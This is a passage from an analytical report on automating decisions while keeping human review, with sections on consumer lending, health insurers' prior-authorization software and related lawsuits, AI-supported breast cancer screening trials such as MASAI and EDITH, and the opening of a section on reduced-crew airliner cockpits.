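Even after a favourable amendment, the lender could still be held liable for refusals it made under the old rule. The Dutch authority fined Uber in 2026 over automated fraud suspensions that Uber says it stopped in 2021. The lender would also still need its challenge team, because the Council's version keeps the right to human intervention and the Consumer Credit Directive separately gives a right to a review.

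The lender can prepare for a change in the law without relying on it. It can make the routing of refusals a configurable setting in the software, hire reviewers to meet the current rule and leave the €240,000 out of the business case. If the amendment passes, the lender will have records of how often its reviewers reversed a refusal, which will help it decide whether to use the new freedom.

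## Health insurance: automatic approvals, denials by clinicians

American health insurers say they already use approve-only automation, the design that suited the lender, but their incentives are different. A lender has a reason to pay for a careful second look because it loses the profit on the loan if it refuses a good borrower, whereas an insurer usually saves money when it refuses a treatment.

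### Why insurers want to automate prior authorization

Prior authorization is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. The doctor sends a request with medical records, and the insurer checks whether the plan covers the treatment and whether the patient needs it. If the insurer doesn't approve the treatment, the patient must usually pay for it or go without. Insurers say the process controls costs, reduces waste and fraud, and protects patients from harm, according to KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (2026).

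The best evidence on automation comes from Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers offer as an alternative to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. The government pays these insurers a fixed amount per member, so they gain by spending less on care. In 2022, they received more than 46 million requests for approval and fully or partly denied about 7.4% of them, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024).

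Handling so many requests by hand is slow and expensive. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* cites the consulting firm McKinsey's estimate that AI could automate 50% to 75% of the manual work, such as gathering medical information and checking it against patient records. Doctors and patients would also benefit from faster answers. The American Medical Association welcomed AI for this purpose in 2023 but wanted a person to examine the patient's records before any denial.

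### One denial saved as much as 145 automatic approvals

The Senate subcommittee obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS (which owns Aetna), the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. All three said that their automation could only approve requests and that people made every final denial on medical grounds.

In October 2022, CVS estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 requests for inpatient admission would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 per approval. Denying 225,000 such requests had saved it $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,000 per denial.

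These figures show which errors CVS had most reason to avoid, but not that it denied care wrongly, because refusing unnecessary care also saves money. In 2019 CVS tested a model for approving admissions automatically, using past requests from its Medicare Advantage members. It counted a decision as a "mistake" if the model approved a request that CVS staff thought should be denied, whether or not the patient needed the care. At a strict setting, 1.5% of the model's decisions were mistakes and CVS would have saved $3.6 million. At a more generous setting, the mistake rate was 2.1% and CVS would have lost more than $400,000.

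Mistakes were most common in post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that follow a hospital stay. Even at the strict setting, the error rate was 5.2%, compared with 0.5% for acute hospital admissions. A later presentation suggested automatically approving 12.2% of requests across the Medicare Advantage division but only 2% of those for post-acute admissions. CVS told the subcommittee that at the time it used these models only to analyse data. In May 2023 it introduced one for skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy.

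An insurer can also reduce the work by requiring fewer authorizations. CVS considered this, but by March 2022 it had "de-prioritized" the plan because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

### More denials without automatic refusal

UnitedHealthcare's documents suggest how software that cannot deny requests may still lead to more denials. In early 2021, the company tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve and those it sent to reviewers. Reviews became faster and denials increased. According to the minutes of an internal committee, denials increased because reviewers found evidence against approval that the original review had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later.

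The committee's explanation may be right, since a better review can find more requests that fail the criteria. But denials could equally have risen because reviewers were refusing more patients who needed the care. UnitedHealthcare would have needed independent doctors to check the new denials to tell the difference, and the Senate report does not mention such a check.

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, while its rate for all requests rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. For skilled nursing facilities, the rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. During this period, the company moved post-acute requests to naviHealth, which its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, bought in 2020.

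The timing does not prove that automation caused the increase. At Humana, denials rose without any evidence that software was responsible. Its denial rate for requests for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat critically ill patients for extended periods, rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022. Much of this increase was probably a return to normal after Humana relaxed its rules during the pandemic, because the rate was already 57.3% in 2019. But in training sessions in late 2021, Humana stressed to reviewers the high cost of these hospitals. A 2023 draft training script for new physician reviewers stated that "a vast majority of these cases" would not meet the criteria. A doctor told this may refuse too many requests even without software.

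### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025). At that speed, the reviews took about 100 hours in total, compared with the 25,000 hours they would have taken at five minutes each.

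Cigna used software called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to process claims for care that patients had already received. As with prior authorization requests, a doctor was responsible for denials. In the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), patients suing Cigna say that its doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims at once without meaningful medical review.

Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits that followed were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

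California law requires "thorough, fair, and objective" reviews of insurance claims. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) describes the central question as whether an algorithm can provide such a review or only a person can. In March 2025, a federal court allowed the suit against Cigna to proceed. Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million people.

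### UnitedHealth's length-of-stay predictions

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group concerns nH Predict, a naviHealth tool that estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with a database of about six million others. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*.

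The plaintiffs claim the tool has a 90% error rate, but that figure is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. They estimate that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those patients probably had unusually strong cases, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how often the other denials were wrong.

A staff target is more direct evidence of the tool's influence. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. On a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. These employees would have had little freedom to depart from the prediction, even if a doctor signed every denial.

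UnitedHealthcare says its medical directors make coverage decisions and that the tool only helps staff, patients and families plan care, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

In February 2025, the judge ruled that federal law barred most of the plaintiffs' claims but allowed two contract claims to proceed. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, so the court can consider whether the company kept that promise.

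The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also hand over any projections of savings on post-acute claims, including savings from buying naviHealth, and records of how it evaluated and disciplined the staff who recommend care. It does not have to hand over the tool's source code or data. A company that promises its customers that clinicians will make decisions should therefore expect a court to examine its business case.

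The plaintiffs want compensation that includes what they overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has given them until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Humana faces a similar class action over the same tool. CVS is fighting a lawsuit by investors and argues that the investors have not shown it used AI to deny requests (Corso, *CVS Renews Bid To Escape Investors' AI Use Suit*, 2026).

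### Laws that reserve denials for clinicians

Federal rules require a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise to review any denial on medical grounds before a Medicare Advantage insurer issues it. Since 2024, these insurers may refuse post-acute care in a particular setting only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for care in that setting. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, said that insurers may use AI to help predict a patient's length of stay but must base the coverage decision on the individual patient's circumstances. The Senate subcommittee objected that CMS had not explained how insurers should keep the prediction from influencing the reviewer.

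California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a licensed physician or another competent licensed health professional deny, delay or change care because it is not medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history. Insurers may use AI in the review, but the AI may not rely solely on data about a group of patients. A tool that only compared a patient with six million others would probably violate that rule.

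Other states passed similar laws in 2025, with important differences in wording. Under Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, AI may not be the "sole basis" for a medical denial, so an insurer might comply by adding a brief human check. Texas bars automated systems from making such a denial, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Arizona's rule comes closest to requiring meaningful human review, but even it sets no minimum review time.

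State laws generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage or to health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law governs both. Many of the patients discussed in this section therefore depend on federal rules and their insurer's promises.

### The 2025 pledge and its 80% target

In June 2025, dozens of insurers made a six-part pledge to the Trump administration. Two of the commitments together describe approve-only automation. In 2027, the insurers would issue at least 80% of electronic approvals in real time, provided the request came with all the necessary documents. Medical professionals would continue to review every request that an insurer declined to approve on clinical grounds.

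The target covers 80% of *approvals*, which is fewer than 80% of requests. The table shows the effect on 1,000 complete electronic requests if an insurer met the target separately for each kind of care. The first denial rate is the Senate report's figure for 2022. The others are for June 2024 and come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*.

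| Type of care | Denied | Approved | Approved in real time | Waiting for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 74 | 926 | 741 | 259 |
| Skilled nursing facility | 120 | 880 | 704 | 296 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 540 | 460 | 368 | 632 |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 650 | 350 | 280 | 720 |

An insurer could meet the target at any denial rate, because denied requests do not count. It could also meet it without approving any rehabilitation stays in real time, if it approved enough simple scans and tests. According to its figures from 2022, CVS automatically approved 76% of Medicare Advantage requests for procedures, but only 11% of those concerning admission to a facility or the length of a stay.

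Paper requests do not count either. When the insurers announced the pledge, the director of Medicare said more than half of prior authorizations still involved paper, phone or fax. If half the requests in the first row were electronic, the insurer would have to answer only about 37% of all requests in real time.

The pledge also promised fewer authorization requirements, which makes the 80% target harder to reach. Suppose the insurer in the first row stops requiring authorization for 110 of the simple treatments it approves in real time. It then gives 631 of its remaining 816 approvals in real time, or 77%, and misses the target even though it has spared patients and doctors 110 requests. A target based on total waiting time would not penalise it for this.

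### Progress and withdrawals in 2026

By mid-2026, insurers had eliminated 6.5 million prior authorizations, or 11%, according to their trade group, AHIP. The figure excludes prescription medicines, and AHIP did not say which services or insurers accounted for the reduction. Patient advocates told KFF Health News that people who need the most expensive care still face disproportionate denials.

Eight of the original insurers did not sign an April 2026 update on the technology for electronic requests. The technology is due to be working by 1 January 2027. Medica, one of the eight, said the update raised a "significant technical and operational hurdle". Another, Alignment Health, objected to sharing confidential patient data. Most said they still supported reform, and after KFF Health News asked about its absence, EmblemHealth said it would sign.

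The pledge is voluntary. The government had promised to track progress and suggested it would publish the results on dashboards, but a year later there were no dashboards. In July 2026, a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would make Medicare Advantage insurers report data on denials.

### The inspector general's findings and the Senate letters

In June 2026, the health department's inspector general published two reports on 19 Medicare Advantage insurers, based on data from June 2024. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that the insurers denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of these denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. NaviHealth, which handled half of the requests, denied 14%, compared with 11% for insurers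 that handled requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of NaviHealth's appealed denials.

Out of 1,000 requests, that makes 120 denials, about 22 appeals and 20 or 21 reversals. The insurer therefore later reversed at least 17% of its own denials. Some reversals may have followed new documents rather than an error by the reviewer. Nobody reviewed the other 98 or so denials on appeal, and patients who appeal probably have better cases, so it would be wrong to assume that 95% of the unappealed denials were mistaken too.

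Insurers reversed fewer denials on appeal for more intensive care (43% for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term acute care hospitals), according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. They denied requests for these facilities much more often, but nH Predict is unlikely to be the reason, because UnitedHealth told the Minnesota court that naviHealth does not use the tool for either kind of facility, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence that it does.

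In July 2026, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley cited these reports in letters to insurers. In the letter to UnitedHealthcare, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked whether the company still barred AI from making final denials, how many of its reviewers were doctors, and what it had done since October 2025 to keep software from unduly influencing those reviewers. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked CVS the same questions. Both companies had two weeks to reply.

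Denial rates for post-acute care rose at some insurers and fell at others between 2022 and June 2024, although the senators wrote that the problem had, "if anything, intensified" since 2022. In long-term acute care hospitals, CVS's denial rate rose from 72.5% to 80% and Humana's from 61.4% to 72%, but UnitedHealthcare's fell from 83.7% to 71%, according to the Senate report and MedCity News' *OIG* (2026). UnitedHealthcare's rate for inpatient rehabilitation also fell, from 71.4% to 66%. June 2024 may not be typical of the year, and it was too early to show any effect of the pledge.

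### How patients can still lose under approve-only automation

As in the claims office, the insurer, not the patient, pays for the software's wrong approvals. But patients can still be harmed in several ways, because the design does not control how clinicians handle the other requests or what the insurer does after an approval.

The clinician may decide too quickly. At Cigna, a doctor was responsible for every denial, but nobody can consider a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds. For expensive care, an insurer can afford a proper review. Fifteen minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour costs $37.50, while CVS saved an average of about $11,000 per denial. If reviewing a cheap test would cost more than the bill, the insurer can simply pay.

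An insurer can detect hurried reviews by logging how long each reviewer has the file open and which records they read. To check whether denials were right, independent doctors should reassess a random sample of all of them, because too few patients appeal for appeals to be a good guide. The inspector general did this for denials from 2019 and found that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's rules, far below the 95% reversal rate on appeal for skilled nursing. The two figures cover different years and kinds of care, but the gap is large enough to show that judging denials only by those that patients challenge can mislead.

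An insurer may also refuse to pay after it has approved the treatment. Jocelyn Austin of New York spent weeks at an addiction treatment centre after her insurer, Independent Health, authorized the stay. She then received a bill for more than $12,000, KFF Health News reports. The approval letters had said that "authorization is not a guarantee of claim payment". Independent Health said the treatment differed from what it had authorized and the medical record did not sufficiently support the bill.

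Insurers need some checks after approval, because a provider might bill for care it never gave. But if they often withdraw automatic approvals, they have only delayed the refusals. Insurers should track the share of automatically approved requests that they later refuse to pay in full, record the reasons, and compare that share with the one for requests that clinicians approved. For stays in a facility, they should also count how often they end coverage earlier than the treating doctor recommends. Lokken's insurer covered his admission, and the dispute is about its decision to end coverage about 19 days later.

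A partial approval can also be a denial. If a doctor requests a skilled nursing facility and the insurer authorizes home visits instead, the insurer has denied the request. In 2022, a stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 on average, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of home visits. An insurer should count a decision as an approval only if it authorizes what the doctor requested, and a clinician should decide any substitution.

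The hardest failure to notice occurs when software sends too many requests to reviewers who are inclined to refuse. The overall denial rate is the share of requests sent to reviewers multiplied by the share of those they refuse. Suppose software approves 7,000 of 10,000 requests and reviewers refuse a quarter of the other 3,000, or 750. If the insurer then makes the software stricter, so that it approves only 5,000, and reviewers still refuse a quarter of the rest, denials rise to 1,250 even though the software itself has not refused any requests.

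The software would previously have approved the extra 2,000 requests, so careful reviewers should refuse few of them. If the refusal rate stays at a quarter, either the software used to approve many unnecessary treatments or the reviewers now treat a referral as a reason to refuse, much as people in the automation bias experiments followed wrong advice.

An insurer can test this by mixing an unmarked random sample of the requests its software would approve with the others it gives reviewers. The insurer should approve the sampled requests whatever the reviewers decide, so that no patient loses care because of the test. Independent doctors can judge the requests the reviewers would have refused. The insurer should also publish referral and denial rates for each type of care, because UnitedHealthcare's overall rate hid the increase in post-acute denials. The inspector general has recommended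 that CMS regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of care and the contractor, but CMS has not yet done so.

How managers measure success can make reviewers more inclined to deny requests. In January 2022, a CVS employee proposed a goal for how often staff referred requests to doctors. The Senate subcommittee read the boss's reply as implying that efforts to avoid "unnecessary" referrals would be judged by how many of the remaining referrals doctors denied. By that measure, every approval by a doctor looks like an unnecessary referral. An insurer can avoid this pressure by judging reviewers on how often independent doctors agree with them and by leaving savings from denials out of the automation project's business case. Without those savings, CVS's business case for automating admissions would have been worth at most $13.3 million.

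## Breast cancer screening: replacing one of two human readers

Lenders and insurers can usually automate approvals more safely than refusals, because the company pays for a wrong approval. But in cancer screening, a wrong all-clear can do the most harm. A woman whose cancer the software misses receives a normal result, so she has no reason to complain, and the cancer may keep growing until she feels a lump or attends her next screening.

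A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a more modest design, in which software took over most of the second radiologist's work but a first radiologist still read every scan.

### Why two people read each scan

In double reading, two radiologists assess each mammogram (a breast X-ray) and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one extra cancer for about 2,300 extra readings, which would take about 45 hours at 50 scans an hour.

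European guidelines recommend double reading, and some national programmes require it. Germany's programme requires two independent radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, so a German clinic could not drop one unless the programme's rules changed. In the United Kingdom, two readers are standard practice, but the law requires only one human. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that under the radiation regulations, a person must sign the report on every X-ray.

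Spending 45 hours of a radiologist's time to find one extra cancer may be worthwhile, but many countries have too few radiologists. The UK is short of almost 2,000 clinical radiologists, a 29% shortfall, and Imperial College London cites a forecast that this will reach 39% by 2029. More than a fifth of the breast radiology workforce is due to retire by 2030, according to LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*. Demand is also growing. The National Health Service (NHS) invited 2.75 million women for breast screening in 2024/25, 10% more than the year before, and recent guidelines recommend screening for wider age groups.

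Replacing the second reader could save less time than some announcements imply. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* suggests that AI could free up "hundreds of radiologists and other specialists". With about 70% of invited women attending, second readers review roughly 1.9 million scans a year. At 50 scans an hour, this takes about 38,500 hours, or about 24 full-time posts. The claim makes sense only if it means part of the working time of several hundred people.

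### How the Swedish design worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. They excluded nobody eligible for screening, and only 127 of the first 80,160 women opted out.

In the AI group, Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scored each examination from 1 to 10 by how likely it was to show cancer. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Among the first 40,000 women in this group, 92% had one reader and 7% had two. The software failed to score examinations for the remaining 0.8%, who got ordinary double reading.

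For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists looked at the images first without the marks and then with them. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. A radiologist made every final decision, and difficult cases could go to a meeting of two radiologists.

The radiologists could see the risk score from the start because Lång and colleagues wanted it to influence their reading, although experiments on automation bias might make hiding it seem safer. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on scans they knew were low-risk and to miss fewer cancers on scans they knew were high-risk. This works only if the scores are good, and in the first part of the trial they were. The riskiest 1.2% of examinations contained 56% of the cancers that screening found.

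### Less reading and more cancers found

The researchers published their results in stages. Lång and colleagues reported on the first 80,000 women, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final outcome. The detection figures for all participants come from a 2025 analysis summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*

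| Measure | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings, first 80,000 women | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| False positives, first 80,000 women | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers found at screening, all women | 6.4 per 1,000 | 5.0 per 1,000 |
| Cancers found between screenings, all women | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Removing the second reader from every scan would have cut readings by at most about half, so the design achieved most of that reduction while keeping two readers for the riskiest scans. At 50 scans an hour, reading the first 80,000 women's scans took 4.6 fewer months of one radiologist's time.

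A business case should not assume that 44% fewer readings means 44% fewer hours. Nobody measured the time spent reading, and a radiologist may read more slowly when no colleague will check the scan. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a 32% cut in reading time when Google's software replaced the second reader in a simulation.

Some of the additional cancers may not have been worth finding. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists with AI found 184 invasive cancers, compared with 165 in the other group, and 60 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38. Some of the in situ cancers would never have harmed the woman, and treating them does harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

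### Why interval cancers matter most

The number of cancers found at screening cannot show how many the readers missed. A new method could raise the detection rate by finding many slow-growing cancers, even if it overlooked some dangerous ones.

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some were missed at screening, while others were invisible at the time or grew afterwards. When researchers look back at the earlier scans, they find highly suspicious signs in about 20% to 30% of cases. In a randomised trial, the cancers nobody could have seen should be about equally common in both groups, so if reading with AI missed more disease, the AI group should have more interval cancers.

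These cancers also tend to be more aggressive. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Bloomberg that deaths would be a better measure of harm but take many years to count, so researchers use interval cancers as a substitute (*AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, The Straits Times).

Before the trial began, the researchers decided to accept the AI design if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the control group had 93. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be chance. Because 18% is just under the 20% limit, the trial narrowly met its criterion. This is good evidence that the AI design is not much worse than double reading, but it does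 not prove that the design prevents interval cancers.

Other results make a hidden increase in missed disease less likely. Screening found 80.5% of all cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, counting interval cancers in the totals. Finding harmless cancers can also raise this percentage, but the AI group's percentage was higher for invasive cancers alone as well. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48), although Gommers and colleagues did not test that difference statistically.

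### Could software clear normal scans alone?

The trial's results are an argument for automating more of the reading. Of the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 30,464 had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found only six cancers among them. They had to read about 5,000 scans, or 100 hours' worth, for each cancer they found. If the software had cleared those women's scans by itself, radiologists would have done about 81% fewer readings than under double reading, instead of 44%. Even without those six cancers, screening would have found 35 more in the AI group than in the other group.

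The trial could not have shown that this was safe. Scaled up to all participants, the six cancers would be about eight. If all eight had surfaced before the next screening, the AI group would have had about 90 interval cancers, still fewer than the 93 in the other group. But the confidence interval would have extended to roughly 30% more interval cancers with AI, beyond the 20% the researchers had agreed to accept.

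The radiologist also had information that the software lacked. Of the 440 women recalled after a single reading, 114 had reported symptoms such as a lump. A programme that let software clear scans without a human reader would need another way to get women with symptoms to a doctor.

AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes an earlier study of old scans, which suggested that the lowest-scoring 60% could be left unread by radiologists without missing any cancer found at screening. A newer trial in Córdoba, Spain, called AITIC, tested a similar approach on 31,301 women in routine screening between 2022 and 2024. The AI software Transpara cleared the low-risk scans, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that this cut the workload by 63.6% and raised detection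 from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, so there were seven more recalls per 1,000 women for one more cancer detected.

Every examination in AITIC also went through ordinary double reading, according to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026). This protected the women and let the researchers count any cancers that radiologists found in scans the software had cleared. But because no woman relied on the software alone, the trial cannot show how many more interval cancers would appear if women did.

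The law is another obstacle. Nash and colleagues conclude that UK law currently prohibits reporting chest X-rays without a human, and the same radiation regulations cover mammograms. They also expect data protection law to require hospitals to let patients opt out. Britain's looser rules on automated decisions are unlikely to change that, because those rules keep the stricter approach for sensitive data such as health records.

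At least one product that reports normal chest X-rays on its own, from Oxipit, has the CE mark required for sale in the EU. The CE mark does not settle who is responsible if the software misses a cancer. When a Stockholm hospital planned to replace one of its two mammogram readers with AI, nearly all the people interviewed for *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging* raised that question. Lång and colleagues kept the final decision with a radiologist partly to avoid such legal uncertainty. Patients may also object. In a survey by Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported letting it work alone.

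### The British trial keeps a human as well

The UK National Screening Committee does not recommend AI for the NHS breast screening programme, according to Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. To get better evidence, the NHS began recruiting in November 2026 for EDITH, a trial planned to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres.

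ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's public registration, describes three groups. In the first, two people read each scan as usual. In the second, AI replaces the second reader. In the third, AI sorts scans into those read by one person and those read by two, much as in Sweden. At least one person looks at every image, and people settle any disagreement about whether to recall a patient.

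The EDITH researchers have already defined success as at least one more cancer detected per 1,000 women, with no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. The increase in recalls in Córdoba would have exceeded that limit. EDITH also randomly assigns one of several AI systems to each centre, so its results will not depend on a single company's product.

EDITH's main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known. Women in England are screened every three years and recruitment is due to run until November 2028, so the full count cannot be ready before late 2031. If the NHS removes second readers after the first results, it won't yet know whether EDITH's readers missed more disease. It could rely on the Swedish interval cancer data in the meantime, but Swedish women are screened every 18 months to two years, so a missed cancer has longer to grow before the next screen in England.

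### What may not transfer from Sweden

All the MASAI scans came from one type of machine, and 16 radiologists at a single unit read them. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read alone. A programme with less experienced staff might get worse results. Programmes that already use one reader may gain little from AI. AuntMinnie reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins in the United States found no significant change in detection or recalls when radiologists used an approved AI tool.

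The software may also be unable to read as many scans as it did in Sweden. In the Aberdeen study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, AI helped find 11 extra cancers. But an old IT fault kept 29% of the women's images from reaching the software, and the software's exclusion rules ruled out 10% of the rest. The evaluation included only about 63% of eligible women. If a programme could use AI for only 63% of its scans, a 44% saving would fall to about 28%.

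Radiologists' skills may fade over a longer period than the trial covered. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterward. The study only compared results before and after, so something else may explain the drop. Training is a more certain problem, because new radiologists learn safely when a colleague reads the same scan, and the Swedish design leaves few scans with two human readers.

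The trial also tested only one version of the software, 1.7.0, and vendors keep releasing new ones. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that they can run updated versions on scans whose outcomes they know. This can show whether an update scores the images less accurately, but not how radiologists will react to the new scores. Even unchanged software can behave differently at a new site. When researchers connected Google's system to live scans at 12 NHS sites, they had to reset its thresholds because the images differed from earlier ones.

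### Setting a target that a trial can support

MASAI's automation target was to remove the second human reading of lower-risk scans. An organisation can set this target without deciding whether software is fit to work alone, and can restore the second reader if results are bad, provided it has kept the staff.

The researchers also wrote down their safety limits before they had any results. Under one weak limit, they would call the design safe after 80,000 women if it found more than 3 cancers per 1,000. The usual rate was 5, so a method that missed three in ten of the cancers double reading finds would have passed. The limit on interval cancers was much more useful because it compared the two groups on the harm that mattered.

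Setting that limit still meant choosing how much harm to accept. A 20 percent increase in interval cancers would have affected about 19 more women among the 53,000 in the AI group. A project team should not make that choice alone. The EDITH researchers consulted patient representatives on their limit for extra recalls, and those representatives could also help decide how many missed cancers to accept in exchange for the time saved.

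Good evidence of this kind takes years to gather. The final Swedish results came nearly five years after the first woman's scan. If a business case counts on the full saving from the first year, the programme would have to cut readers before anyone knew whether that was safe. The business case should budget for both readers until the results arrive, except in the part of the programme testing the new design. A programme that closely resembles the Swedish one could start from the published results, as many Swedish regions have done, but should still plan for the possibility that its own results will be worse.

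After the trial, the organisation should reduce human review only under the conditions tested. In breast screening, one experienced radiologist should read scans scored 1 to 9, and two should read scans scored 10. The organisation should gather new evidence before making a major software update or raising the threshold for a second reader. Letting software clear scans alone would need a separate trial, with a limit on interval cancers and enough women to test whether the software stays within that limit.

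A programme can keep some double reading without losing much of the saving. Suppose it screens 100,000 women a year and gives a second reader a random 5% of the 92,000 scans that now get only one reader. The extra 4,600 readings would reduce the saving by about 5%, give new radiologists practice alongside a colleague, and show whether single readers had begun to recall too many or too few women. But the sample would contain only about five cancers a year, too few to reveal a rise in missed disease. To detect such a rise, the programme has to keep counting interval cancers among all the women it screens.

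## One pilot instead of two in the airliner cockpit

Airliners, like breast screening programmes, use two people partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls for much of a long flight while the other sleeps. The EU's aviation regulator commissioned a study of the risks before changing any rules. The results, published in June 2025, did not support the proposal.

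The proposal concerns cockpit automation in general, including autopilots, automatic collision avoidance and systems that monitor the pilot's alertness. Some of these systems may use AI, but the safety question is the same for conventional software.

### Fewer pilots on long flights

Cockpit crews have shrunk for decades. In the 1950s, an airliner could have a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. In 2017, Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to look into having fewer than two pilots in the cockpit. Airbus expected the technology to be ready in some of its aircraft by 2025. It also worked with the airline Cathay Pacific on Project Connect, which aimed to have one pilot in the cockpit for most of a long-haul flight, also by 2025.

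Under the proposal, called extended minimum-crew operations, both pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing. During the cruise, they would take turns to sleep, in breaks of two to two and a half hours. EASA treated flights with only one pilot on board as a separate, later step.

The savings would come from long flights, where limits on working hours force airlines to add a third pilot if the planned duty is too long for two, and a fourth if it is too long for three. In Khaleej Times' *Flydubai Tel Aviv flight diversion* (2026), aviation analyst Saj Ahmad calls extra pilots a major burden because they earn high salaries and airlines already struggle to recruit them.

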